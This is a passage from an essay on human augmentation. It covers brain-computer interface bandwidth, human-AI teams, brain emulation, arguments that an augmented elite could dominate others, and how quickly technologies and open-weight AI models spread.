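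| UC Davis | 256 electrodes in the speech area of the motor cortex | Two years of accurate speech at home, in one person | Speech for more patients |
| Merge Labs | Molecules and ultrasound in place of electrodes | Nothing yet | Far more bandwidth, for people in general |
| Subsense | Inhaled particles and a magnetic cap | Nothing yet | Medical use first, then a consumer product |

In *Think Fast*, the rival company Paradromics advertises a much higher figure, more than 200 bits per second on a benchmark it designed itself. The benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, not how quickly a patient can make choices with it.

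### Is bandwidth the problem?

Musk told an interviewer that Neuralink's purpose was to let people be "symbiotic with AI", because communicating through fingers is too slow. He called this a bandwidth problem. On this view, a person's thoughts are fast and rich, but typing and speaking are too slow to convey them fully.

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister tested this idea in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) by calculating how much information people handle per second in many tasks. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so typing conveys 10 bits per second. Speech at a comfortable pace for listeners conveys 13 bits per second.

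Perhaps slow muscles explain these numbers. To check, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks in which people take in information before they have to act on it:

- **Blindfold Rubik's cube:** One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or nearly 12 per second.
- **Memorizing cards:** The 2018 record holder memorized a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, which gives 18 bits per second.
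- **Memorizing binary digits:** The record holder memorized 1,467 ones and zeros in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

Most measurements of the speed of human thought over nearly a century fall between 5 and 20 bits per second, according to Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*. The senses take in about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having far more to express than the mouth allows "the Musk illusion". People could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if they could think them all at once, but they think them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk would communicate with a computer through a brain implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

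Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. It counts 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂(10) × 10. But this treats each group as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Real movements are much more predictable, since someone who decides to walk to the door makes one choice and takes the steps from habit.

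Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* is more persuasive. Angle sells brain implants as the head of Paradromics, but he accepts a limit of 10 to 50 bits per second and admits that it seems to "upend" the hope of transcendence through them. He still wants high-capacity implants, for two reasons. An implant has to record a great deal of brain activity to find the few bits that matter, just as a speed camera has to take a detailed picture to read a license plate of a few characters. Patients also want to see their children's faces, and having a computer describe the faces in words is a poor substitute.

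A more serious doubt is whether behavior reveals how fast people think. All the measurements depend on people using their bodies, so they might miss a faster stream of ideas that never reaches the muscles. Jiang treats this as an open question, but he points out that a person also has to choose and confirm what to express. An implant might detect a word someone considered and rejected, or anger they decided to keep to themselves. Sending these to a computer would transmit more data, but no more of what the person meant to say. Software can save some time by predicting the user's intentions, but the user still has to approve the prediction for it to count as theirs.

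I think the bandwidth argument also goes wrong about what makes it hard to keep up.

Ten bits per second is enough to instruct an AI, since one short sentence can start it on a month of work. Checking the work is slower. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours to read a 90,000-word report written by an AI. A faster connection could deliver the report instantly, but the person would still have to understand it. The blogger mdserruya makes a similar point with the line "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo" in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*.

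### Does a hybrid beat the machine alone?

A hybrid might still be useful if the person knows things that the machine doesn't. Chess was an early test of this idea. In 1993, Vinge proposed that some tournaments admit teams of people and computers. He hoped this would encourage research on amplifying human intelligence, as admitting computers had encouraged research on AI.

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer at each player's side. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. With computers, both men could avoid simple tactical mistakes, so Kasparov lost much of his advantage.

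In a 2005 online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov credited their skill at managing the programs. So people could still improve a chess computer's play eight years after Deep Blue beat him.

The advantage didn't last, because as programs improved, a human partner had fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to spoil a good move. Correspondence chess still lets players use computers and gives them days to think, but nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. It is hard to say exactly when humans no longer added anything, because organizers stopped holding large tournaments that tested it.

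*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) is the broadest review of human–AI teams, but it covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the teams did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when the person was better than the AI, but usually made results worse when the AI was better. Teams did relatively well at creating things such as text, and badly at making decisions.

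To improve on the answers of a more accurate machine, a person has to know when to overrule it. Suppose an AI answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A person who overrules it ten times helps only if more than five of those answers were wrong. If the AI improves to 99 correct answers, only one is left to fix, and a person who fixes it but also overrules two correct answers lowers the score to 98.

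Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever other help they liked. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. A brain implant might help with the missing details, but users would still have to judge which suggestion to trust.

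Professionals have had mixed results with AI. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the returning programmers took about 18 percent less time with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably higher, because many programmers were avoiding the study or holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. In another 2025 study, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that Procter & Gamble employees working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it.

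These workplace studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, and leave out AI working alone. They can show that AI gives its users an advantage over other people, but not that those users do better than AI would by itself. For now, people using AI clearly do better than AI alone in some jobs, including research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because AI still cannot finish much of the work without them. At OpenAI, though, the share it can finish is rising fast. As in chess, a hybrid seems most useful while the machine is good but still makes mistakes that a person can spot.

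### Emulation and Hanson's few hundred

A whole brain emulation would get around the 10-bit limit by speeding up the mind itself. If a computer ran an emulated person a thousand times faster than a biological brain, that person could handle about 10,000 bits per second. This would be Vinge's weak superhumanity. (Whether the copy would still be the same person is a separate question.)

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson worked out what might follow if human brains could be emulated on computers. He calls the emulated people "ems". Making one would require a detailed scan of a brain, a model of how each type of brain cell behaves, and a computer powerful enough to run the emulation. The em would remember the original person's life and could do the same work.

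Unlike a person, an em can be copied in moments. Suppose a copy costs $5 an hour to run and an equally skilled human earns $40. Employers would keep adding copies until competition pushed the wage down to about $5. Hanson therefore expects that most ems would earn barely enough to pay for their hardware and that biological humans couldn't compete for most jobs. Humans who owned shares or property could live well from them, because the economy might double every month or so, but those who owned nothing would depend on others.

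Copying also explains why so few people would supply the workforce. Today the best accountant in a city has time for only some of the jobs, but an em accountant could be copied to fill all of them. If she does 10 percent more work per hour than the second-best accountant, and both cost $5 an hour to run, employers have little reason to hire the second-best. Jobs call for different talents and temperaments, so more than one person would be copied, but Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred people.

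In Hanson's scenario, the elite would be a few hundred people copied into billions of workers, who would do most of the work in the economy. Copies of the same person might trust each other enough to act together in business and politics, but most copies would work long hours for very little pay. This differs from the usual idea of an augmented elite as a small number of people with unusual abilities.

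Hanson's scenario requires emulation to arrive before AI can do the same work more cheaply. He thought this likely because AI research seemed so slow that it might take centuries to reach the human level, but his forecast now looks wrong. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 a cubic millimeter of mouse brain was mapped. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, and a wiring diagram doesn't fully show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. Advanced AI might speed up this research, but the emulations would then enter an economy that already had AI workers.

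His reasoning about copies also applies to those AI workers. A company can run a million copies of its best AI model, so it has little reason to run the second-best model at the same cost.

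## The argument that an augmented elite would dominate

Most people who worry about an augmented elite imagine something closer to an aristocracy than to Hanson's copied workers.

### How the worry developed

A reader of Vinge's 1993 draft warned that amplifying individual people would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge made the same point in the version he published later that year, without mentioning the reader. He linked it to his worry about how deadly human competition can be, but softened this by observing that losers in the modern world often copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. Today's language models are a poor test of his idea that a machine might be kinder, because they learn from human writing and could pick up human rivalry from it.

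The Princeton geneticist Lee Silver portrayed the elite as a hereditary class in his 1997 book *Remaking Eden*. *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998), an extract from the book, describes the United States in 2350. A tenth of Americans are "GenRich", with synthetic genes that their families have added over many generations, and they control the economy and the media. The rest, the Naturals, are laborers and low-paid service workers. Marriages between the classes are rare, and most of these couples are infertile because the two classes are becoming separate species.

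In Silver's scenario, parents would bring this about without any government plan, because they want their children to succeed. He thought that Aldous Huxley, in his novel *Brave New World*, was wrong to expect the state to take control of reproduction. He doubted that governments could stop parents, since a small business could run a genetic clinic anywhere, whereas a nuclear weapon costs billions of dollars and needs materials that states control.

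In Silver's story, the GenRich get their abilities from synthetic genes, but much of their advantage comes from money. Their children go to well-equipped private schools, while public schools have lost so much funding that they teach Naturals only the basic skills for menial jobs. A rich minority could create the same inequality in schooling without genetic engineering.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama also focused mainly on genes, and added an argument about rights. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) expected elites to use genetic enhancement first and to build their social advantages into their children's genes. Thomas Jefferson had written that nature does not create some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama thought political equality depended on this being true, and that biotechnology could make it false. He thought support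 for equal rights could then weaken by itself, without the elite having to seize power. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) asked whether anyone could risk not following once some people had moved ahead.

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who directed an artificial-brain project in China, expected a war over whether to build "artilects", machines of godlike intelligence. *The Artilect War*, a paper that summarizes his 2005 book of the same name, describes three groups. Cosmists want to build artilects, and Terrans want to prevent it. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding parts to their brains, and some of them hope this will avoid the conflict, since everyone could do the same.

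De Garis thinks the Cyborgs would only bring the war closer, because Terrans would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he imagines adding a grain of sand to a newborn's brain, with every atom working as a computer. He estimates the grain would have perhaps a billion times the brain's computing ability, and says the baby would no longer be human. In his scenario, the Terrans would have to attack while they could still win, and billions of people would die.

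This account relies mostly on machines and less on implants. De Garis adds a useful point about timing. The first augmented people would be few and vulnerable, and everyone would know that this might not last. His predicted death toll is much less convincing, because he got it by extending a trend from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars, and no war since 1945 has come close to continuing that trend.

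In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017) expects bioengineering and brain–computer interfaces to upgrade an elite while AI takes everyone else's jobs. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, even dictatorships paid for mass education and health care because they needed capable soldiers and workers. Once machines do those jobs, he argues, most people will belong to a "useless class" with no economic or military value and therefore no political power. The Long and Short's *Superhuman after all* quotes his suggestion that some elites may then stop providing standard health care for the poor and upgrade "a handful of superhumans" instead. However, Smith (2016), in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, reports that Harari saw the superclass as "a distant possibility".

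The physicist Stephen Hawking thought the change could come sooner. In 1998 the Mail & Guardian reported that he had told President Clinton that humans would probably redesign themselves completely during the next thousand years. In his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in 2018 after his death, he predicted that people would learn how to modify intelligence and aggression this century. He thought governments would probably ban the genetic engineering of humans, but that some people would be unable to resist it. Unimproved humans would then be unable to compete, and would presumably die out or become unimportant. Hawking's fear differs from Silver's because it doesn't depend on improved humans ruling the rest.

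### The argument in five premises

These worries combine into one argument:

1. Augmentation gives people a large advantage in ability.
2. Only a few people get it first.
3. Their lead lasts or grows.
4. They can turn their advantage into power over others.
5. They have no sufficient reason to hold back, and nothing else constrains them.

The conclusion is that everyone else lives under domination.

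Small doubts about each premise add up. If each of the five had a 70 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about 17 percent. But they are not independent, because a group with an enormous advantage in ability would probably find it easier to keep its lead and to escape control. The real chance could therefore be much higher than 17 percent. The conclusion could also be true even if the argument fails, for instance if a few people dominated everyone else by owning the AI.

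### What domination means

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known modern account of domination in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and nobody can hold it to account, even if it never interferes. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave still needs his permission to act and has good reason to keep him in a good mood.

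Suppose a superhuman ruler keeps everyone healthy and prosperous, rarely overrules anyone, and wants nothing in return. Nobody can remove her or appeal her decisions. The table applies four common complaints about elites to her.

| Complaint | Meaning | Does it apply to her? |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality | Some people have more than others | Yes for power, but incomes could be equal |
| Exploitation | One person takes unfair advantage of another, often of their work | No, because she needs nobody's work |
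| Harm | One person makes another worse off | No, most people are better off |
| Domination | One party can interfere with another at will and without answering for it | Yes, completely |

Vinge's most hopeful scenario is close to this one. He wanted people who stayed unaltered to be treated well, and suggested that they might even seem to be the masters of "godlike slaves", though they would not really be in control.

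In the first chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama similarly observes that nobody in *Brave New World* is hurt and everybody gets what they want. He objects that its people have lost their human nature, whereas Pettit would object that they cannot dismiss the Controllers who run their world.

Pettit's definition makes half of the fifth premise unnecessary. If nothing constrains the augmented, they dominate everyone else even if they have excellent reasons to be kind. Their motives determine only whether they also exploit or harm people.

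Some philosophers, including Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, think freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere, not on whether they could. On this view, people would lose very little under an augmented ruler who was certain to leave them alone. But it would be hard to be certain of that. Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a vastly expanded mind could have for the mind it used to be, and it might have even less for people who had never changed.

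Thomas Simpson, another philosopher, objects that Pettit's definition covers too much. Any large enough group could band together and overpower any individual, so by that definition everyone already seems to be dominated by everyone else. But a crowd has to organize first, and its members may disagree, lose interest or fear arrest. The superhuman ruler doesn't need anyone's agreement, and that difference seems enough to keep the concept useful.

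### Would augmentation give a large advantage?

Silver expected scientists to identify all 100,000 human genes within a decade, and to work out each one's function a decade or two after that. Humans turned out to have only about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects, so nobody knows of a package of genes that would produce a scientific mind.

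Parents can already choose among embryos, but the gains are modest. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much selection could raise IQ if genetic tests captured all the relevant inherited differences. They assumed that these differences give a couple's embryos a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would add about 11.5 points. That would move an average child to about the 78th percentile, which is a real benefit but not enough to let the child dominate others. Real tests are much less accurate. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the genetic scores available then.

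Repeated selection could do more. Shulman and Bostrom thought that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five generations might raise IQ by up to 65 points. This would take more than a century at the normal pace of human reproduction, but less if laboratories learned to produce eggs and sperm directly from embryonic cells.

Fukuyama expected drugs to augment people before other technologies did. In 2002 he predicted that drugs to increase intelligence and short-term memory would appear within ten to fifteen years. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers Ritalin, modafinil or another stimulant and asked them to solve difficult packing puzzles. The volunteers tried harder than they did on a placebo but got no better results, because they chose worse moves.

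Brain implants do not yet help healthy people think better, so AI on an ordinary screen is the strongest augmentation available. This weakens the first premise, because an augmented person's rivals can use AI too. The user's intelligence also matters less as AI gets better at a task, as happened in chess.

The first premise is therefore false for genes, drugs and implants today. It could still come true, because a sped-up brain emulation would have an advantage unlike anything in the evidence so far.

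### Do intelligent people end up with power?

Sweden has unusually good evidence on who gains political power, because for decades its military tested nearly all young men. In 2017 Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues compared these scores with records of who later won office. Politicians scored higher than the people they represented, even after the researchers allowed for family background.

Business looks similar. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found in 2018 that the typical chief executive of a large Swedish company was in about the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. But for each of these chief executives, more than a hundred other managers had a better combination of cognitive ability, personality and height and never got such a job. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol found in 2023 that cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then leveled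 off. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them.

Ability helps people reach powerful positions, but most very able people never reach one. Too much ability may get in the way. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton studied 379 managers and found that colleagues' ratings of their leadership peaked at an IQ of about 120. People may prefer leaders whose reasoning they can follow. That preference is a weak obstacle to an augmented politician, who could presumably learn to speak more simply.

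All of these studies compare people within the normal human range. A curve that levels off within that range may rise again far beyond it, and people who expect this often compare humans with animals. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be a tool of humans, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Humans dominate chimpanzees partly because human adults reason better, but much of humanity's power over other animals comes from knowledge built up over generations and from working together in very large groups. A lone, unarmed person could not control a forest full of chimpanzees. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and human children aged two and a half. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but they were much better at learning from others. Unaugmented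 humans would still have their libraries, weapons and governments, so they would start from a much stronger position than chimpanzees did.

### Numbers and institutions

In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester later gave a simple formula for the advantage of numbers in battle. If every fighter can aim at every enemy, then

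S = qN²

where S is a side's fighting strength, q is the effectiveness of each fighter and N is the number of fighters. Suppose an elite makes up 1 percent of the population and fights the other 99 percent. Each of its members would have to be 99², or about 9,800, times as effective as an ordinary person for the two sides to be equal.

If the elite could split the majority into ten equal groups and fight them one after another, it would need to be only about 980 times as effective. If each member had 98 robots that fought as well as ordinary people, the elite would need no personal superiority. The formula is crude even for battles, and politics is not a battle, but divided opponents and command of machines may matter more than any plausible gain in intelligence.

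Small groups have often ruled large ones by dividing them or using their labor. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed nearly 300 million people in India. They did not need to be far more intelligent than the people they governed, because they relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and tax collectors and faced no united opposition.

Harari argues that a biologically superior elite would be new, since kings may have thought themselves abler than peasants but were not. His example also shows that rulers have never needed superior ability. An article in Reason makes a similar reply to Fukuyama, pointing out that tyranny and slavery were common when no human was enhanced.

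Control of armies, property and public office has usually mattered more than intelligence, though intelligence can help people gain it. An augmented person without such control might achieve little, while a rich family that already has it might need only a small improvement to strengthen its position. Augmentation would therefore be most dangerous when used by people who are already powerful.

Harari's argument about useless masses is the strongest reason to doubt that people's numbers will keep protecting them. Strikes and mutinies work because employers need workers and rulers need soldiers. His 2017 claim that most humans were already useless to the military was premature, since Russia called up 300,000 reservists for its war in Ukraine five years later. But if machines do eventually replace most soldiers and workers, refusing to cooperate will lose much of its force. The elite's power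 would then come from the machines, whether or not its members had changed their own brains.

### Buchanan's reply

The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks critics are wrong to assume that enhancement benefits one person only at another's expense. In his 2011 book *Beyond Humanity?* he counts literacy, numeracy and computers as enhancements too. Many abilities become more valuable as other people acquire them. Someone who can read benefits from living among people who can write, and a scientist who invents a vaccine helps people who could never have invented it. Buchanan therefore expects governments to have the same reason to spread useful enhancements as they have to pay for schools. The sociologist James Hughes's *Embracing Change with All Four Arms* similarly defends human genetic engineering as part of a radically democratic politics and rejects the idea that technologies always serve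 ruling interests.

Trade could spread the benefits further, even if augmented workers were better at everything. Suppose an augmented worker can produce 100 designs or 20 meals in a day, while an ordinary worker can produce 1 design or 10 meals. Cooking one meal takes the augmented worker as long as making five designs. If they swap one design for one meal, the augmented worker saves the time needed for four designs, and the ordinary worker spends a tenth of a day cooking to get a design that would have taken a whole day to make.

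This protects ordinary workers only while they are the cheapest source of something. If a robot can cook a meal for a hundredth of the price of a design, nobody will pay an ordinary worker much more than that to cook one.

Buchanan has a good answer to the claim that enhancement must make the unenhanced poorer, but a weaker one to the fear of domination, since the benevolent ruler's subjects would get vaccines too and still be dominated. His example of literacy is more helpful against that fear, because reading let ordinary people learn the law, organize, and keep watch on their rulers. But literacy could do this only once it had spread widely. William Caxton set up England's first printing press in 1476, but about half of the women who married in England in the early 1840s still could not sign their names.

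## How long an early advantage would stay with a few

Literacy took centuries to spread through England, but Kurzweil expects brain enhancements to spread within a few years because he thinks they will quickly become cheap. If he is right, the first augmented people would soon lose their lead, and the argument about an elite would fail because its third premise would be false.

### Kurzweil's price argument

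In a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* that replies to his critics, Kurzweil (2005) describes how information technologies become cheap. At first only the rich can afford them, so the elite gets them early, but they work badly. Then they work a bit better and are merely expensive. Later they work quite well and are inexpensive, and in the end they work extremely well and cost almost nothing.

Kurzweil's favorite example is the mobile phone. Motorola's first handheld model went on sale in 1983 for $3,995, took ten hours to charge and gave half an hour of talking time. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'* quotes him as saying that about three-quarters of people now have a phone, and that the problem of unequal access "goes away over time". On the website for his 2005 book, he estimated that a technology took about ten years to go from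 unaffordable to very cheap. He expected this to fall to five years by 2015 and to two or three by 2025.

Kurzweil's rule is that the price of information technology halves every year, and AI has become cheaper even faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, so it halved roughly every seven and a half months. But GPT-4 was the best model available in early 2023 and is now far behind, so the price of a given level of quality can fall sharply while the best version stays expensive.

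His other example, AIDS drugs, supports him less well. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, and American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half the next year. So the treatment already worked well when it cost more than $10,000 a year. It became cheap in poor countries after 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered copies for about $350 a year. Competition and political pressure probably lowered the price more than technical progress did. Kurzweil himself called it tragic that millions of people had died because rich countries had not done more to share the drugs.

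Joseph Ting, an Australian public health researcher, raised the worry about an elite with Kurzweil in an exchange of letters, *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014). Kurzweil replied that the world already had about six billion mobile phones. Ting answered that a new iPhone was still far better than a cheap Nokia with no internet access, and he expected enhancements to show the same lasting gap. Kurzweil partly accepts this. He told PBS that richer people would have access to more proprietary information, but that free alternatives would raise "the floor" for everyone else.

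Like Buchanan's reply, this answers the fear of poverty better than the fear of domination, which depends on how far ahead the leaders are.

### What a delay is worth

A simple model illustrates how much a delay matters. Suppose the leaders' ability doubles every D years, and everyone else follows the same path L years later. At any moment the leaders have had L/D more doublings than the followers, so the ratio between them is

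leaders' ability ÷ followers' ability = 2^(L/D)

| Lag (L) | Doubling time (D) | Leaders' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 10 years | 1 year | 1,024 times |
| 2 years | 1 year | 4 times |
| 2.5 years | 5 months | 64 times |

If ability doubled only every 35 years, as the American economy does, a ten-year delay would hardly matter. But Kurzweil expected the nonbiological part of people's minds to double in capability at least once a year. At that rate, the ten-year lag he estimated in 2005 would give the leaders a thousandfold advantage, and a two-year lag would make them four times as able. If capability doubled every five months, as his 2045 threshold requires, a lag of two and a half years would make them 64 times as able.

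His reply is therefore most convincing if progress is slow, which is not what he expects. A shorter lag narrows the gap only if the lag shrinks faster than the doubling time. If both halve, the leaders' advantage stays the same.

Someone with a thousand times as much computing power would not get a thousand times as much done, especially if a slow human brain had to direct it all. But if these ratios are taken literally, an advantage of 1,024 would be just enough, under Lanchester's formula, for an elite of 1 percent to defeat a majority split into ten groups. An advantage of four would be far too small.

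### Ceilings and leads that grow

Some abilities have a ceiling. Glasses can give most people good eyesight, and richer people can't buy eyesight that is a thousand times better. If followers are L years behind the leaders, they reach the ceiling L years after them and the gap closes. With a ten-year lag and yearly doubling, the leaders' advantage would fall from 1,024 times to 32 times five years after they reached the ceiling, and disappear after ten. Basic literacy is a little like this, which helps explain why it could eventually make people more equal.

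Kurzweil estimates that a two-pound computer could in principle perform up to 10⁴² calculations per second, about 86 doublings above the roughly 10¹⁶ of a human brain. In a human-machine hybrid, the human part might set a much lower limit. If people can use only so much help from a machine, everyone might reach that limit fairly soon.

A lead can also widen if the leaders use their ability to improve themselves. Suppose their ability doubles every year, while everyone else's doubles every two years. Starting from equality, the leaders would be 32 times as able as everyone else after ten years and 1,024 times as able after twenty, and the number of years by which everyone else trails would keep growing.

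In an intelligence explosion, even a constant lag could produce a growing advantage. If ability follows the runaway curve 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T, the ratio is

1 + L/(T − t)

If everyone else lags the leaders by one year, the leaders are only 10 percent ahead ten years before T, the date when the curve would become infinite. They are twice as able as the others one year before T, and eleven times as able about five weeks before. Physical limits would stop the curve before T, but perhaps not before the leaders had gained a decisive advantage.

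A temporary lead doesn't always become permanent, however. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. One case proves little, and the Americans had few bombs at first, but it shows that a group with a great advantage may be unable or unwilling to keep others from catching up.

### Advantages that depend on others lacking them

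In his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people not having them. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable.

Height is the usual example of an enhancement that helps a person only if others lack it. A tall person may do better at basketball or in dating, but making everyone four inches taller would give nobody these advantages. Resistance to infection is the opposite, because each person is safer when others have it too. Many mental enhancements are a mix of the two.

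| Enhancement | Benefit if everyone has it | Benefit only if others lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Almost none | Success in some sports, and in dating |
| Resistance to infection | Better health and fewer epidemics | Almost none |
| Memory | Easier learning | A higher rank in competitive exams |
| Faster reasoning | More discoveries and fewer mistakes | Winning lawsuits, negotiations and trades |

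Kurzweil's price argument works well for the benefits in the middle column but badly for those in the last column, because an enhancement stops giving an advantage over others once they can all afford it. Wealthy people then have a reason to pay for the next version. Ting expected competitiveness and prestige to keep the best enhancements expensive.

Kurzweil predicts that supporters of augmentation will win any public debate about it, since people with enhanced intelligence will be "far better debaters". He offers this as a reason to expect that augmentation will go ahead, but it is also an example of a positional advantage, though he doesn't call it one. If the first augmented people could win every argument about who should be augmented next, they could influence the rules before anyone else caught up.

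### How quickly technologies spread

The best long-run evidence comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which covers 25 major technologies from the past two centuries in 139 countries. Its curves for telephone use, for example, have much the same shape across countries but start at different times and reach different heights. The starting time shows how long a country took to adopt the technology, and the height shows how intensively people used it.

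On average, a technology took 42 years to arrive. The difference in lags between rich and poor countries has narrowed greatly, which supports Kurzweil. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within very few years of each other. But the gap in how intensively countries use technologies has widened, and on average non-Western countries used them only 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. This supports Ting, who complained about the quality of phones and networks in poor countries.

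Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how technologies spread account for about three-quarters of that increase. The slow arrival of technologies outside the West mattered most in the nineteenth century, and their low intensity of use there mattered most in the twentieth.

The simple model can account for differences in intensity of use by dividing 2^(L/D) by the followers' intensity as a share of the leaders'. If that share were 47 percent, the leaders would be about twice as well off even if the technology arrived everywhere on the same day.

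AI is spreading quickly but unevenly. According to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's figures, 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, and the gap had grown. If use in the South rose by one percentage point a quarter, roughly the current worldwide pace, the South would reach the North's present level in about three years, which is close to the lag Kurzweil predicted for 2025.

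These figures count a person who asks a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Evidence on how intensively people use AI is much weaker. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports a Microsoft survey in which 58 percent of AI users worldwide said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier. In Singapore the figure was 66 percent, and 82 percent among the most advanced users. Respondents were judging their own work, and Microsoft sells AI, but the answers suggest that advanced users gain more from the same tools.

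Brain implants may spread more slowly than phones or chatbots because each one requires surgery. Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve, are the closest precedent. American regulators first approved one in 1984, and the worldwide total didn't reach a million until about 2022. The World Health Organization estimates that some 430 million people need help with disabling hearing loss, although hearing aids are enough for many of them.

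### The delay in open-weight AI

AI on a screen is the strongest augmentation available today, so the delay before everyone can get the best AI is a useful measure of L. An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the release date of each major open-weight model with the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

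Several of the leading open-weight models were about two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds an average delay of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the delay at six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident.

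Mozilla calculates that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. The length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind, so the ratio is 2^(4.4/5.5). Closed models can handle some tasks of eight to twelve hours that open models will manage about four months later. If the delay were eight to ten months, closed models could complete tasks roughly three times as long.

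This advantage of 1.74 times is close to what the model gives for much older technologies. A lag of 42 years, with ability doubling every 35 years, produces an advantage of about 2.3 times. The comparison is loose, because Comin and Mestieri count their 42 years from a technology's invention, not from when the leaders adopted it. The lag has shrunk from decades to months, but the doubling time has shrunk about as much. If closed models began to improve twice as fast and open ones stayed 4.4 months behind, the advantage would rise to about 3 times.

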